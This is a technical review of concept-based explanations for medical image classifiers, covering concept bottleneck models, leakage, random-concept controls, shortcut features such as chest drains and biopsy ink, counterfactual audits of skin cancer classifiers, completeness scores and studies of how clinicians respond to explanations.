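Kumar and Ahuja did not test FACE or LAD. LAD could do poorly on SURF despite its high insertion and deletion scores, especially if SURF used LAD's percentages as importances, because the percentages ignore the head's weights. Running SURF on the fundus classifier would show whether the 25 concepts and their percentages can account for the classifier's scores. It would not test the phrases that name the concepts, because SURF's formula does not use names either. The perfect explanation in the randomisation test would still have an error of zero if all its concepts were called "exudate".

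## Classifiers rebuilt to decide through named concepts

Instead of searching a finished classifier for concepts, developers can build a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which has to use them. Patrício and colleagues write the calculation as

diagnosis = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g turns it into concept scores c₁ to cₙ, and the head f turns those scores into a diagnosis. The head is usually linear:

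score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b

Suppose a retinopathy model gives a photograph 0.9 for "exudate" and 0.5 for "haemorrhage". If the weights for these concepts are 2 and 1, and the constant is −1, the score is 1.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.3, and "exudate" contributed exactly 1.8. A doctor who sees no exudates in the photograph can change the 0.9 to 0, and the score falls to −0.5.

The main argument for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) is that their explanations are faithful to the classification head by construction. The head calculates the diagnosis from concept scores, and that calculation is the explanation, whereas LAD and CRAFT have to estimate how a classifier uses its concepts. But the guarantee covers only the step from scores to diagnosis. A neural network still produces the "exudate" score, which may not measure exudates despite its name.

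### Concept scores without annotation

The original CBMs learned their concepts from images that people had labeled for each concept, but few medical datasets have such labels. Later versions freeze a trained encoder and get their concepts from other sources. A post-hoc CBM takes concept directions from a separate annotated dataset, much as TCAV does, or from the text encoder of a VLM.

A label-free CBM needs no images annotated with concepts. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP scores the training images against each concept. A program then learns a matrix that turns the encoder's activations into similar scores, and trains a linear head on those scores. VLG-CBM, a 2024 variant, replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from the object detector Grounding DINO.

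For the skin image dataset ISIC2018, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* found that language models often proposed concepts that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch". The classifier's head may still give such a concept a large weight.

Patrício and colleagues instead replaced the head with a language model, which reads the names of the skin lesion concepts that the VLM detected and chooses between melanoma and a benign mole. The best combinations had a balanced accuracy 1.5 to 8 points higher than a conventional CBM's on three datasets.

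### Leakage

A concept's score can carry information about the diagnosis that the concept's name doesn't convey, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict the class "male".

Here is an invented medical example with 200 patients, half of whom have retinopathy:

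| Patients | Exudates visible | "Exudate" score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with retinopathy | Yes | 0.9 |
| 40 with retinopathy | No | 0.3 |
| 100 without retinopathy | No | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model labels exudates correctly in every photograph. A head that reports retinopathy at any score above 0.2 diagnoses all 200 patients correctly. Someone who knew only whether exudates were visible could diagnose at most 160 correctly, because 40 patients have retinopathy without exudates. Those 40 score 0.3, while patients without retinopathy score 0.1. The difference must come from something other than exudates, perhaps haemorrhages or the border left by a camera, but the explanation for those 40 patients would still give "exudate" as the reason.

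*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, called task leakage, as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept label, Ĉ the model's score and Y the diagnosis. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the true label gives 0.40 bits of information about the diagnosis and the score gives 1 bit, the most possible. Scores can also leak information about other concepts, as when an "exudate" score reveals whether there are haemorrhages.

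Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would solve the problem in this example, but with many concepts, the pattern of errors in the rounded scores can still reveal the diagnosis. Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so ordinary accuracy tests won't detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* starts with the concepts least related to the class and checks whether their learned scores predict the class better than their true labels do.

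### Random words in place of concepts

If the concept names matter, replacing them with nonsense should make the model less accurate. WaffleCLIP ran a similar test in 2023 and found that CLIP classified everyday images about as well with random words or characters as with descriptions written by a language model.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same problem in CBMs. Models built on random strings of letters or terms from Roman law still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. The reason is that many CBMs use one linear step to get from activations to concepts and another to get from concepts to classes, and two linear steps in a row amount to one:

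score = W₂(W₁a) = (W₂W₁)a

where a is the list of activations. The earlier invented classifier, with its exudate activation a₁ and border activation a₂, shows how this works. Its retinopathy score is 0.1a₁ + 3a₂. Now define two nonsense concepts, "wooden spoon" = a₁ + a₂ and "contract law" = a₁ − a₂. The head can recover the original score exactly:

1.55 × "wooden spoon" − 1.45 × "contract law" = 0.1a₁ + 3a₂

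For the patient with activations of 2 and 1, this gives 1.55 × 3 − 1.45 × 1 = 3.2, as before. The explanation is faithful to the new head, but a doctor can learn nothing about the eye from it.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that such a recovery can work with fewer concepts than activations. If the activations vary along only m independent directions, m random concepts can be enough. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, post-hoc and label-free models did only marginally better than models using the same number of random concepts.

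Researchers have tried to limit this in two ways. VLG-CBM's developers proposed comparing models at the same small number of effective concepts, meaning those with a non-zero weight for a class. The head then has fewer scores from which to reconstruct the activations, although even a single score can leak, as the exudate example shows. Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear layer before the concept scores, so the two steps no longer collapse into one. With this change, using nonsense concepts instead of relevant ones lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, from 85%. The model with nonsense concepts must therefore still have chosen the right class about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

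### When concept labels are systematically wrong

Random-concept tests show that accuracy is poor evidence that concept names are correct, but they don't show whether the names in a particular model are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this directly with artificial images of single objects whose shapes, colours and textures they knew. They trained CBMs on several sources of concept labels and classified the images in two ways. One used the head that the CBM had learned. The other applied the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. With 36 classes, random guessing would be right 3% of the time.

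| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned head | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels, but from very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The learned head was almost perfect in every row because it had adapted to whatever the scores contained. Grounding DINO's 85% concept accuracy is also misleading. The detector was poor at finding the concepts in these images, but a model that mostly predicts "absent" will usually be right if most concepts are absent.

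The most useful comparison is between random errors and a VLM's errors. Wrong labels do no lasting harm if, for every activation,

average of (assigned label − true label) × activation = 0

Random errors roughly satisfy this condition and cancel out during training. If a VLM labels images as containing a boat whenever they contain water, its errors don't satisfy the condition, and the "boat" score partly measures the presence of water.

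Artificial shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs these VLMs were trained on, so the table may exaggerate the problem. But medical labels can have the same fault. Mehta and colleagues assigned concepts by disease, so the wrong "exudate" labels go to patients who have retinopathy but no exudates. These errors are correlated with any activation that helps detect retinopathy. A CBM trained on such labels would learn an "exudate" score that is partly a retinopathy score.

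The last row of the table matters to a hospital that takes its concepts from someone else's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell those images from the hospital's own. The better the classifier separated the two sets, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. The check doesn't require concept labels for the hospital's images.

### Correcting the concepts

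Another test replaces a model's concept scores with the true values. If the head relies on what the names mean, its predictions should improve. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a label-free CBM showed almost no improvement. The difference in scale might partly explain this, since a head trained on graded scores may respond oddly to zeros and ones.

Patrício and colleagues got a better result on skin lesions, where correcting the concepts raised balanced accuracy on all three datasets. The language model in their system receives a list of concept names, so it has no graded scores to exploit. This protection weakens when they add solved examples of similar images to the prompt, as CBVLM does, because the correct diagnoses in those examples give the language model information about the image that the concepts don't contain. Adding one such example raised accuracy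 on the PH² dataset substantially, to 84 or 85% depending on the language model.

### An audit of CT scans

Most of these controls used everyday or artificial images. The closest large medical test is an audit published in August 2026, *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) collected 376,194 phrases from radiology reports and represented each CT scan as a weighted mixture of the phrases' text encodings, whereas an ordinary CBM has a separate score for each concept. They then trained linear classifiers for 221 diagnoses in patients' health records and looked for the phrases that best matched each classifier's direction.

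Only 97 different phrases filled the 221 top places. A phrase about calcified arteries came first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Both the calcification and many of these diagnoses could be associated with age, though calcified arteries are not evidence of depression. Wu and colleagues point out that a matching direction doesn't prove that the classifier used the finding in any particular patient.

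For 86 diagnoses, they also rebuilt the mixture from phrases that clinical rules linked to the disease. The typical list shrank to 1,744 phrases, less than 0.5% of the original, but the average AUROC was 0.751, versus 0.741 for the full list. Classifiers with very different explanations can therefore be about equally accurate.

This doesn't prove that the restricted classifiers use the clinical evidence, because a mixture of 1,744 related phrases can also carry other information, such as the patient's age. Repeating the test with 1,744 phrases about unrelated diseases would show how much the clinical rules contribute.

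### Adding image features beside the concepts

Basing every diagnosis on a short list of concepts can reduce accuracy, especially without expert annotation. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, compared several designs for detecting breast cancer. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Model | Breast ultrasound | Mammography |
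|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder, no concepts | 93.5 | 82.4 |
| CBM on a CLIP encoder, annotated concepts | 91.8 | 81.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 80.1 | 72.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM with image features added | 87.0 | 77.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| MedCBR | 94.2 | 84.0 |

The label-free CBM was not much better than chance on ultrasound. Adding image features to the post-hoc model recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it also let the head bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats such bypasses as a direct route for leakage.

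Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, use a bypass by design. Their head receives the encoder's features a together with the concept scores Wa. If V and U are the head's weights for the features and the concepts, then

score = Va + U(Wa) = (V + UW)a

The concept scores are a linear function of features that the head already receives, so they add no information. A head that gave every concept a weight of zero could reach the same diagnoses. Unsurprisingly, the model is almost as accurate as a transformer without concepts on the skin dataset HAM10000 (99.05% versus 99.13%). A label-free CBM reached 93.61%.

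The formula also makes the concepts' contributions ambiguous, because different combinations of V and U give identical scores for every patient. "Exudate" could account for most of a diagnosis under one combination and none of it under another. Hu and colleagues show examples in which changing a concept reverses the diagnosis, so their trained head does give some concepts weight. Replacing all the concept scores with their averages and measuring the fall in accuracy would show how much the head depends on them.

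Hu and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful, but they measure stability. They add slight noise, designed to mislead the model, to an image and compare the concept vectors before and after:

change = |c₂ − c₁| / |c₁|

On HAM10000, the smallest amount of noise gave a change of 0.14 for the proposed model and 0.33 for a label-free CBM. The improvement comes from a step that adds random noise to the input and then removes it; without that step, the change was 0.34. Stability is useful in a clinic, where images are often noisy, but a model that ignores the image, as LLaVA-Med did, would also be stable.

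### Writing the explanation after the diagnosis

Harmanani and colleagues' MedCBR has no concept bottleneck. One branch of the network predicts cancer from the image features, and another predicts concepts such as "spiculated margin" from the same features. A language model then writes an explanation based on the predicted probability of cancer, the predicted concepts and the relevant part of the BI-RADS guideline.

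The concepts may still influence the diagnosis indirectly, because training on them changes the shared encoder. But if someone corrected a concept for one patient, the text might change while the predicted probability of cancer stayed the same. The language model is also given the prediction before it writes, so its task is to justify that prediction.

Harmanani and colleagues also tested a strict bottleneck with the same guideline-based training. Its AUROC was 92.0% on ultrasound and 83.1% on mammograms, 2.2 and 0.9 points below MedCBR. Some hospitals might accept that loss to get a diagnosis that depends on the listed concepts.

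A radiologist rated the explanations for 20 cases. MedCBR scored about 95% for interpreting individual concepts correctly. Qwen2.5-VL, which diagnosed the images itself, scored 100%, even though on ultrasound it found only 30% of cancers and recognised none of the benign lesions. Its explanations followed the guideline well but often discussed concepts that were not in the image.

On bird photographs, MedCBR's language model sometimes flagged a predicted feature that contradicted the field guide, so it doesn't justify every input. A stronger test would give it the same medical concepts with the opposite diagnosis. If it wrote an equally convincing explanation, the text would reveal little about why the classifier had predicted cancer.

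### Showing where each concept is

An ordinary CBM can output "exudate" without showing where the exudate is. *ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) addresses this with a transformer that has a separate token (a set of numbers) for each concept. The tokens collect information from the image patches, and the model combines their attention with another heatmap to produce a map for each concept. Training requires only whole-image labels, so nobody has to outline lesions.

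The maps were fairly accurate for colours in real skin lesions, with Dice scores of 73 to 79% for the full version. For four kinds of retinal lesion, the score was only 40%, though this was the best of the methods compared. Small lesions are harder to locate, and a doctor checking for microaneurysms would need much better maps.

ViConEx-Med predicts concepts but gives no diagnosis, so it can't show which concepts a diagnosis depends on. Its maps could still help reveal leakage in a CBM. If the map for "exudate" covered the camera border, a doctor would have reason to distrust the score. A map in the right place would be weaker evidence for trusting the score, because the score might also use information from elsewhere.

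### A chest X-ray classifier rebuilt

*Beyond Explanation*, a 2026 paper from Iowa State University and Mayo Clinic, rebuilds an existing classifier, a DenseNet trained on chest X-rays. The researchers kept its encoder and mapped the activations linearly into BiomedCLIP's space. They then built a bottleneck from ten concepts found in radiology reports and trained a new head for five findings. The table compares the original classifier with the bottleneck. Recall is the share of X-rays with a given finding in which the model detects it.

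| Finding | Recall, original | Recall, bottleneck | AUROC, original | AUROC, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Consolidation | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Oedema | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Effusion | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Atelectasis | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The largest difference is for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Of every 100 X-rays with consolidation, the original classifier found 5 and the bottleneck found 71, so the two models disagreed on at least 66. The concepts that led the bottleneck to report consolidation in those X-rays cannot explain why the original classifier missed it.

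Much of the bottleneck's higher recall for consolidation could come from a lower threshold rather than better recognition of the finding. For every 100 X-rays with consolidation, the original classifier reported it about 10 times and the bottleneck about 180 times, including false positives. Precision fell from 0.50 to 0.39, and AUROC also fell slightly. The higher AUROCs for oedema and effusion are better evidence that the new head uses the encoder's information differently, because changing a threshold cannot raise the AUROC.

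Training a new head on this dataset was apparently enough to produce the improvement without concepts. A new linear head on the original encoder, without any concepts, had an average AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 82.0% for the bottleneck. The bottleneck chose the correct finding slightly more often, in 57.0% of cases compared with 53.7%. The paper doesn't report a test with random concepts, so it is unclear whether the ten names contributed to that difference.

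### Flipping concepts to change the diagnosis

*Beyond Explanation* also uses the bottleneck to investigate wrong diagnoses. For each error, a program does the following:

1. It ranks the concepts by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score for the correct diagnosis.
2. It sets the top concept to 0 and then to 1, and checks whether either value produces the correct diagnosis.
3. If neither does, it tries every combination of zeros and ones for the top two concepts, then the top three, up to a fixed limit.

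The resulting flips show which scores the new head depends on. The paper treats them as a way to separate causal concepts from spurious ones, but as with TCAV, if the "effusion" score also reflects chest tubes, a flip cannot show which of the two mattered. The program may also return more concepts than necessary, because it returns the top two even if the second alone would correct the diagnosis.

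More seriously, the program accepts any values that produce the correct diagnosis, even if they are false for the patient. It might correct a missed case of oedema by setting "effusion" to 1 when the X-ray shows no effusion. The researchers used successful flips as extra training examples for the head, so such a case would train it to associate oedema with an effusion that wasn't there. Accepting only flips that agree with the radiology report would avoid this.

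After this extra training, accuracy on the chest X-rays rose from 57.0 to 59.0% and AUROC from 82.0 to 84.0%. The flips came from held-out images, and the paper doesn't make clear whether these were separate from the final test images. If they overlapped, part of the improvement would come from training on test images.

The same method had less effect on ultrasound images of ovarian masses from Mayo Clinic. The bottleneck used 34 concepts from clinical records, such as papillary projections and ascites. The main test set had 164 images, and a second had 644 that differed more from the training data.

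| Model | Accuracy, main test | AUROC, main test | Accuracy, other test | AUROC, other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models combined | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.730 | 0.840 |
| Bottleneck | 0.850 | 0.916 | 0.740 | 0.839 |
| Bottleneck after extra training | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.753 | 0.839 |

The bottleneck lost four percentage points of accuracy on the main test, or about seven images, although the paper describes it as preserving the original accuracy. On the other test, the extra training corrected about eight more images out of 644 without changing the AUROC. Specialists reviewed the ultrasound predictions and flips, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the concepts.

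## Features a classifier uses that the concept list omits

A method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts cannot report a feature that isn't on the list, however accurate its labels are. Worse, it may attribute the missing feature's influence to a listed concept that tends to occur with it.

Suppose the invented retinopathy classifier from earlier scores 200 fundus photographs, adding 3 to the score for a dark camera border and 0.2 for exudates. The camera that leaves the border is in a specialist clinic, and it took 80 of the 100 photographs with exudates and 20 of the 100 without.

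| | With exudates | Without exudates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average added by exudates | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average added by the border | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Average score | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

An analyst whose list includes "exudate" but not "camera border" would find that photographs with exudates score 2.0 higher, which is ten times the real effect of exudates. A better VLM would not fix this error, because every exudate label in this example is already correct. Measuring the effect of an "exudate" direction in the activations would avoid the error only if that direction did not also encode the border.

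*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* examines how OpenFlamingo, a general model that answers questions about images, judges whether skin lesions are malignant. One of the concepts that most increased the "malignant" score was "Purpura/Petechiae", a clinical term for bleeding under the skin. But the images that activated this concept most strongly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark lesions for biopsy. A doctor who saw only the concept's name would have thought the model was responding to bleeding rather than ink.

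Medical dictionaries don't solve this problem. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that their UMLS-based vocabulary cannot cover every abdominal disease, anatomical variant or contextual finding.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The best-known shortcut in chest X-rays involves pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, so a drain predicts pneumothorax in the training data, but only because someone has already diagnosed the patient. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of a DenseNet-121 whose AUROC was 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The classifier was worse at detecting pneumothorax in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

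VLMs seem to have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that every model tested except CXR-CLIP detected pneumothorax better when the X-ray showed a chest drain. The gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure that combines precision and recall.

Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of one such model, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUROC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. The classifiers may still have used drains, because the study also split the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain status. Within each group, either every X-ray has a drain or none does, so a classifier that detected only drains could not separate patients with pneumothorax from those without and would score 0.5 in both groups.

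The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had produced them for patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed the drain in three of the five X-rays that the researchers inspected. It also reported drains in 46% of the test X-rays without pneumothorax, which seems high. A better test would be to erase the drain from an X-ray and measure the change in the classifier's score.

Some of the evidence a classifier uses comes from outside the lungs. In *Mask of Truth*, models trained and tested on X-rays with a box covering the lungs detected effusion with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93. Models trained on complete X-rays did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images that showed only the lungs. Some of this evidence may be legitimate, because fluid can lie outside the outline of the lung, but a concept list limited to lung findings could not cover the rest.

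Adding devices and artefacts to the vocabulary would help, but a classifier can also use a clinical finding as a shortcut for a different diagnosis. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this with an image generator that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. The researchers kept the six findings that the generator added most reliably, then ran the original and edited X-rays through four existing models.

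In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised the Ark+ model's scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of the increases may be correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart as well, in 92% of images when it added oedema and 35 to 50% when it added most other findings. But most edited X-rays had no medically unrelated extra findings. A doctor might well accept "lung mass" as the reason for a pneumonia diagnosis, since the two can occur together.

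### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues first identified what changes a classifier's output, then asked doctors to name it. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the audit in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

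The audit covered five classifiers that distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD). DeepDerm was a reproduction of a famous academic classifier, and ModelDerm was an early version of a product later approved in Europe. The last, called SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition. The researchers tested all five on melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them, in this way:

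1. They trained an image generator for each classifier on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary clinical photographs, making ten in all. Each generator learned to alter an image until the classifier gave a chosen output. The result had to look realistic and stay close enough to the original for the generator to change it back.
2. From each original, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other prevents errors that the generator makes in every image from looking like reasons for the diagnosis.
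3. The researchers discarded pairs that didn't fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. Dermatologists removed those with visible artefacts. The final set used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs, the same ones for every classifier.
4. Two dermatologists examined the pairs without knowing which version was which. They recorded which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each had assessed 100 pairs, the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

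The conclusions depend on how the generators were trained. An earlier version of the technique trained the generator to make each altered image resemble real images with the same prediction. If malignant images often contained rulers, the generator might add a ruler even when the ruler had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the altered images with all real images, so training did not reward the generator for adding anything that left the classifier's output unchanged.

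The table shows some of the main differences. The last column reflects the medical literature and the opinion of dermatologists.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Sign that dermatologists use? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
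| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Either direction, depending on the classifier | Not in guidelines, but may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical photographs | No |
| Prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical photographs | No |
| Pinker image | Either direction, depending on the classifier | No |

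Darker lesions were the most common difference, appearing in most pairs. The classifiers therefore used medically relevant features, and an explanation based on pigment would have been true but incomplete. A concept list that describes only the lesion, like the melanoma checklist behind Derm7pt, omits the colour balance of the photograph and the texture of the surrounding skin.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour separately by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their dataset. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's, matching the pattern in the generated pairs. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference in lighting or camera settings could therefore change a diagnosis.

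They confirmed only this feature with a separate experiment, because they had no reliable way to change a feature such as a pigment network by itself. The generated pairs often differed in several ways at once. They could not show, for example, whether darker surrounding skin represented a darker skin tone or poor lighting. This feature was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin.

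The audit also measured how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, not how strongly that difference affected the score. A subtle change could have a large effect yet rarely appear in their notes. If a classifier used a pattern that neither dermatologist could see or describe, the audit would have missed it.

The reasons for these associations are uncertain. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the dermatologists who led the study, suggests that many melanomas in a training set may have happened to be on hairy skin. That could explain the results for some clinical photographs, but in dermoscopic images hair usually made the prediction more benign.

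Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version looked more malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. So a classifier whose judgements look reasonable to doctors may not be the most accurate at diagnosis.

### Newer audits with generated images

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to tissue slides. Its method, MoPaDi, converts part of a slide into a list of features, changes the features to raise the score for another class, and turns them back into an image. Pathologists then describe what changed.

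One of the classifiers predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic marker in bowel cancer. The researchers separated changes in staining from changes in tissue structure and found that structure accounted for most of the shift in its predictions. This is reassuring because staining can vary between laboratories for reasons unrelated to the patient. The classifiers used features from MoPaDi's own encoder, though the researchers confirmed the trends with independent classifiers. To explain an existing classifier, a hospital would need a version of the method that follows that classifier's output.

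In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, experts could not distinguish generated fundus photographs from real ones, and the added lesions were clinically meaningful. Such images are useful for teaching, but realism can get in the way of an audit. If removing the camera border is enough to reverse the invented classifier's diagnosis, an image that also removes the exudates would look more like a healthy patient's photograph but reveal less about the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative image for an audit is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it isn't the most realistic.

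### Starting with words or with behaviour

DeGrave and colleagues identified colour balance as a feature without having to suspect it in advance. Their generator altered images in whatever ways changed the classifier's prediction, and dermatologists then described the alterations. A method that starts with a list of concepts can test only the features someone has put on the list.

A very long concept list is less likely to omit features that the classifier uses. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* tested the 20,000 most common English words along with dermatological terms. On chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", a word that a list of diseases would not have included. It responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

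The researchers also tested whether their method could distinguish a feature the model used from one that merely accompanied its predictions. They trained models on artificial images in which a feature such as a shape was linked to one class, then audited the models on images with the link reversed. Their method, which uses the model's activations and gradients, found the correct direction of the feature's effect in 92% of 60 cases. A method that only correlated CLIP's labels with the model's outputs found it in 18%. A longer concept list would not have fixed the second method, because that method measured what the images had in common rather than what the model used.

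Even with a list of 20,000 words, someone had to look at the images to discover that the concept "Purpura/Petechiae" stood for ink. The researchers then added purple dots to generated images of skin. The dots raised the malignancy score for darker skin whether or not the prompt included solved examples, but for lighter skin only when it didn't. The method failed on features defined by their position, such as left and right, so it could miss a mark that matters only in one corner of an image.

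*AnyBottle* (2026) selects the few dozen features needed for a task before naming them, which makes it practical to test each name carefully. It still recommends a human check, because a correctly named feature can be a shortcut. For example, a feature might be accurately named "chest drain", but the presence of a drain is the wrong reason to diagnose pneumothorax.

A hospital that has only a word-based method can improve it most simply by adding rulers, ink, text markers, tubes, camera borders and colour casts to the concept list. This would catch known shortcuts, but finding unexpected ones would still require an audit that starts from the classifier's behaviour.

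### Completeness

Completeness measures how much of a classifier's performance a set of concepts can recover. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the usual score. They compute concept scores from the activations, train a small network to rebuild the activations from those scores, and pass the result through the rest of the original classifier. Then

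completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If the original classifier is right 90% of the time, the rebuilt version 86%, and guessing 50%, completeness is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9.

A low completeness score suggests that the concept list omits something, but it doesn't show how much. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose output depends on whether an odd number of features is present. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the output, so a list missing one feature has zero completeness even though every feature on it matters.

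A high completeness score is easier to misread, because a concept can score well even if the classifier doesn't use it. In the example with 200 photographs, the classifier reports retinopathy whenever the border is present, and correct exudate labels match its output for 160 of them. If we treat that output as the right answer, "exudate" has a completeness of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, although removing the exudates would not change any diagnosis. If the clinic's camera had taken 95 of the photographs with exudates and five of those without, completeness would be 0.9.

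The formula for completeness doesn't include the concepts' names, so a long list of random concepts like those Schmalwasser and colleagues tested could score high. Leakage can raise the score in the same way.

The completeness formula also compares the concept-based predictions with the true diagnoses, not with the original classifier's predictions. If the concept-based version and the original are each right for 90% of patients, completeness is 1, but they could disagree about as many as 20% of patients. The concepts might then fail to explain the mistakes that a doctor wants to understand.

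*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a different check, which erases every listed concept and counts how many predictions change. For the invented classifier, erasing "exudate" would change none, correctly showing that the list omits something important. But a long list can pass this test too easily. Erasing 1,024 independent directions in a DenseNet-121 would remove everything the head receives, regardless of which concepts the directions were named after, and the paper's vocabulary started with 1,500 concepts.

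Some bottleneck models pass extra information from the image to the head to make up for missing concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested three of these on artificial images of robots, with foot shape missing from the concept list. Even when all the listed concepts were perfectly corrected, none did better than an ordinary neural network. In one of them, CEM, a probe could recover the foot shape with 99% accuracy for robots with unfamiliar feet, but CEM made little use of this information.

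### Whether doctors notice

Doctors generally like explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Most of the studies looked at heatmaps and similar methods, and only six looked at concept-based explanations. The table covers all types of explanation and counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

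| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Clear preference for a method | 18 | 14 |
| Avoiding uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

The evidence is weak even for the favourable outcomes. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

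Studies of concept explanations mostly measure whether clinicians find them useful or prefer them. In the largest study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concepts to heatmaps. One study measured performance and found that interactive concept explanations improved seven radiologists' scoring of prostate scans.

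In a study of six clinicians, explanations that combined scores for visual attributes with typical example images raised the clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result under heatmap-type methods, although attribute scores are much closer to concepts. They conclude that concept explanations help doctors judge predictions without making them complacent, citing the ultrasound and gastroenterology studies. But their table of safety outcomes lists neither study, so this conclusion has little support.

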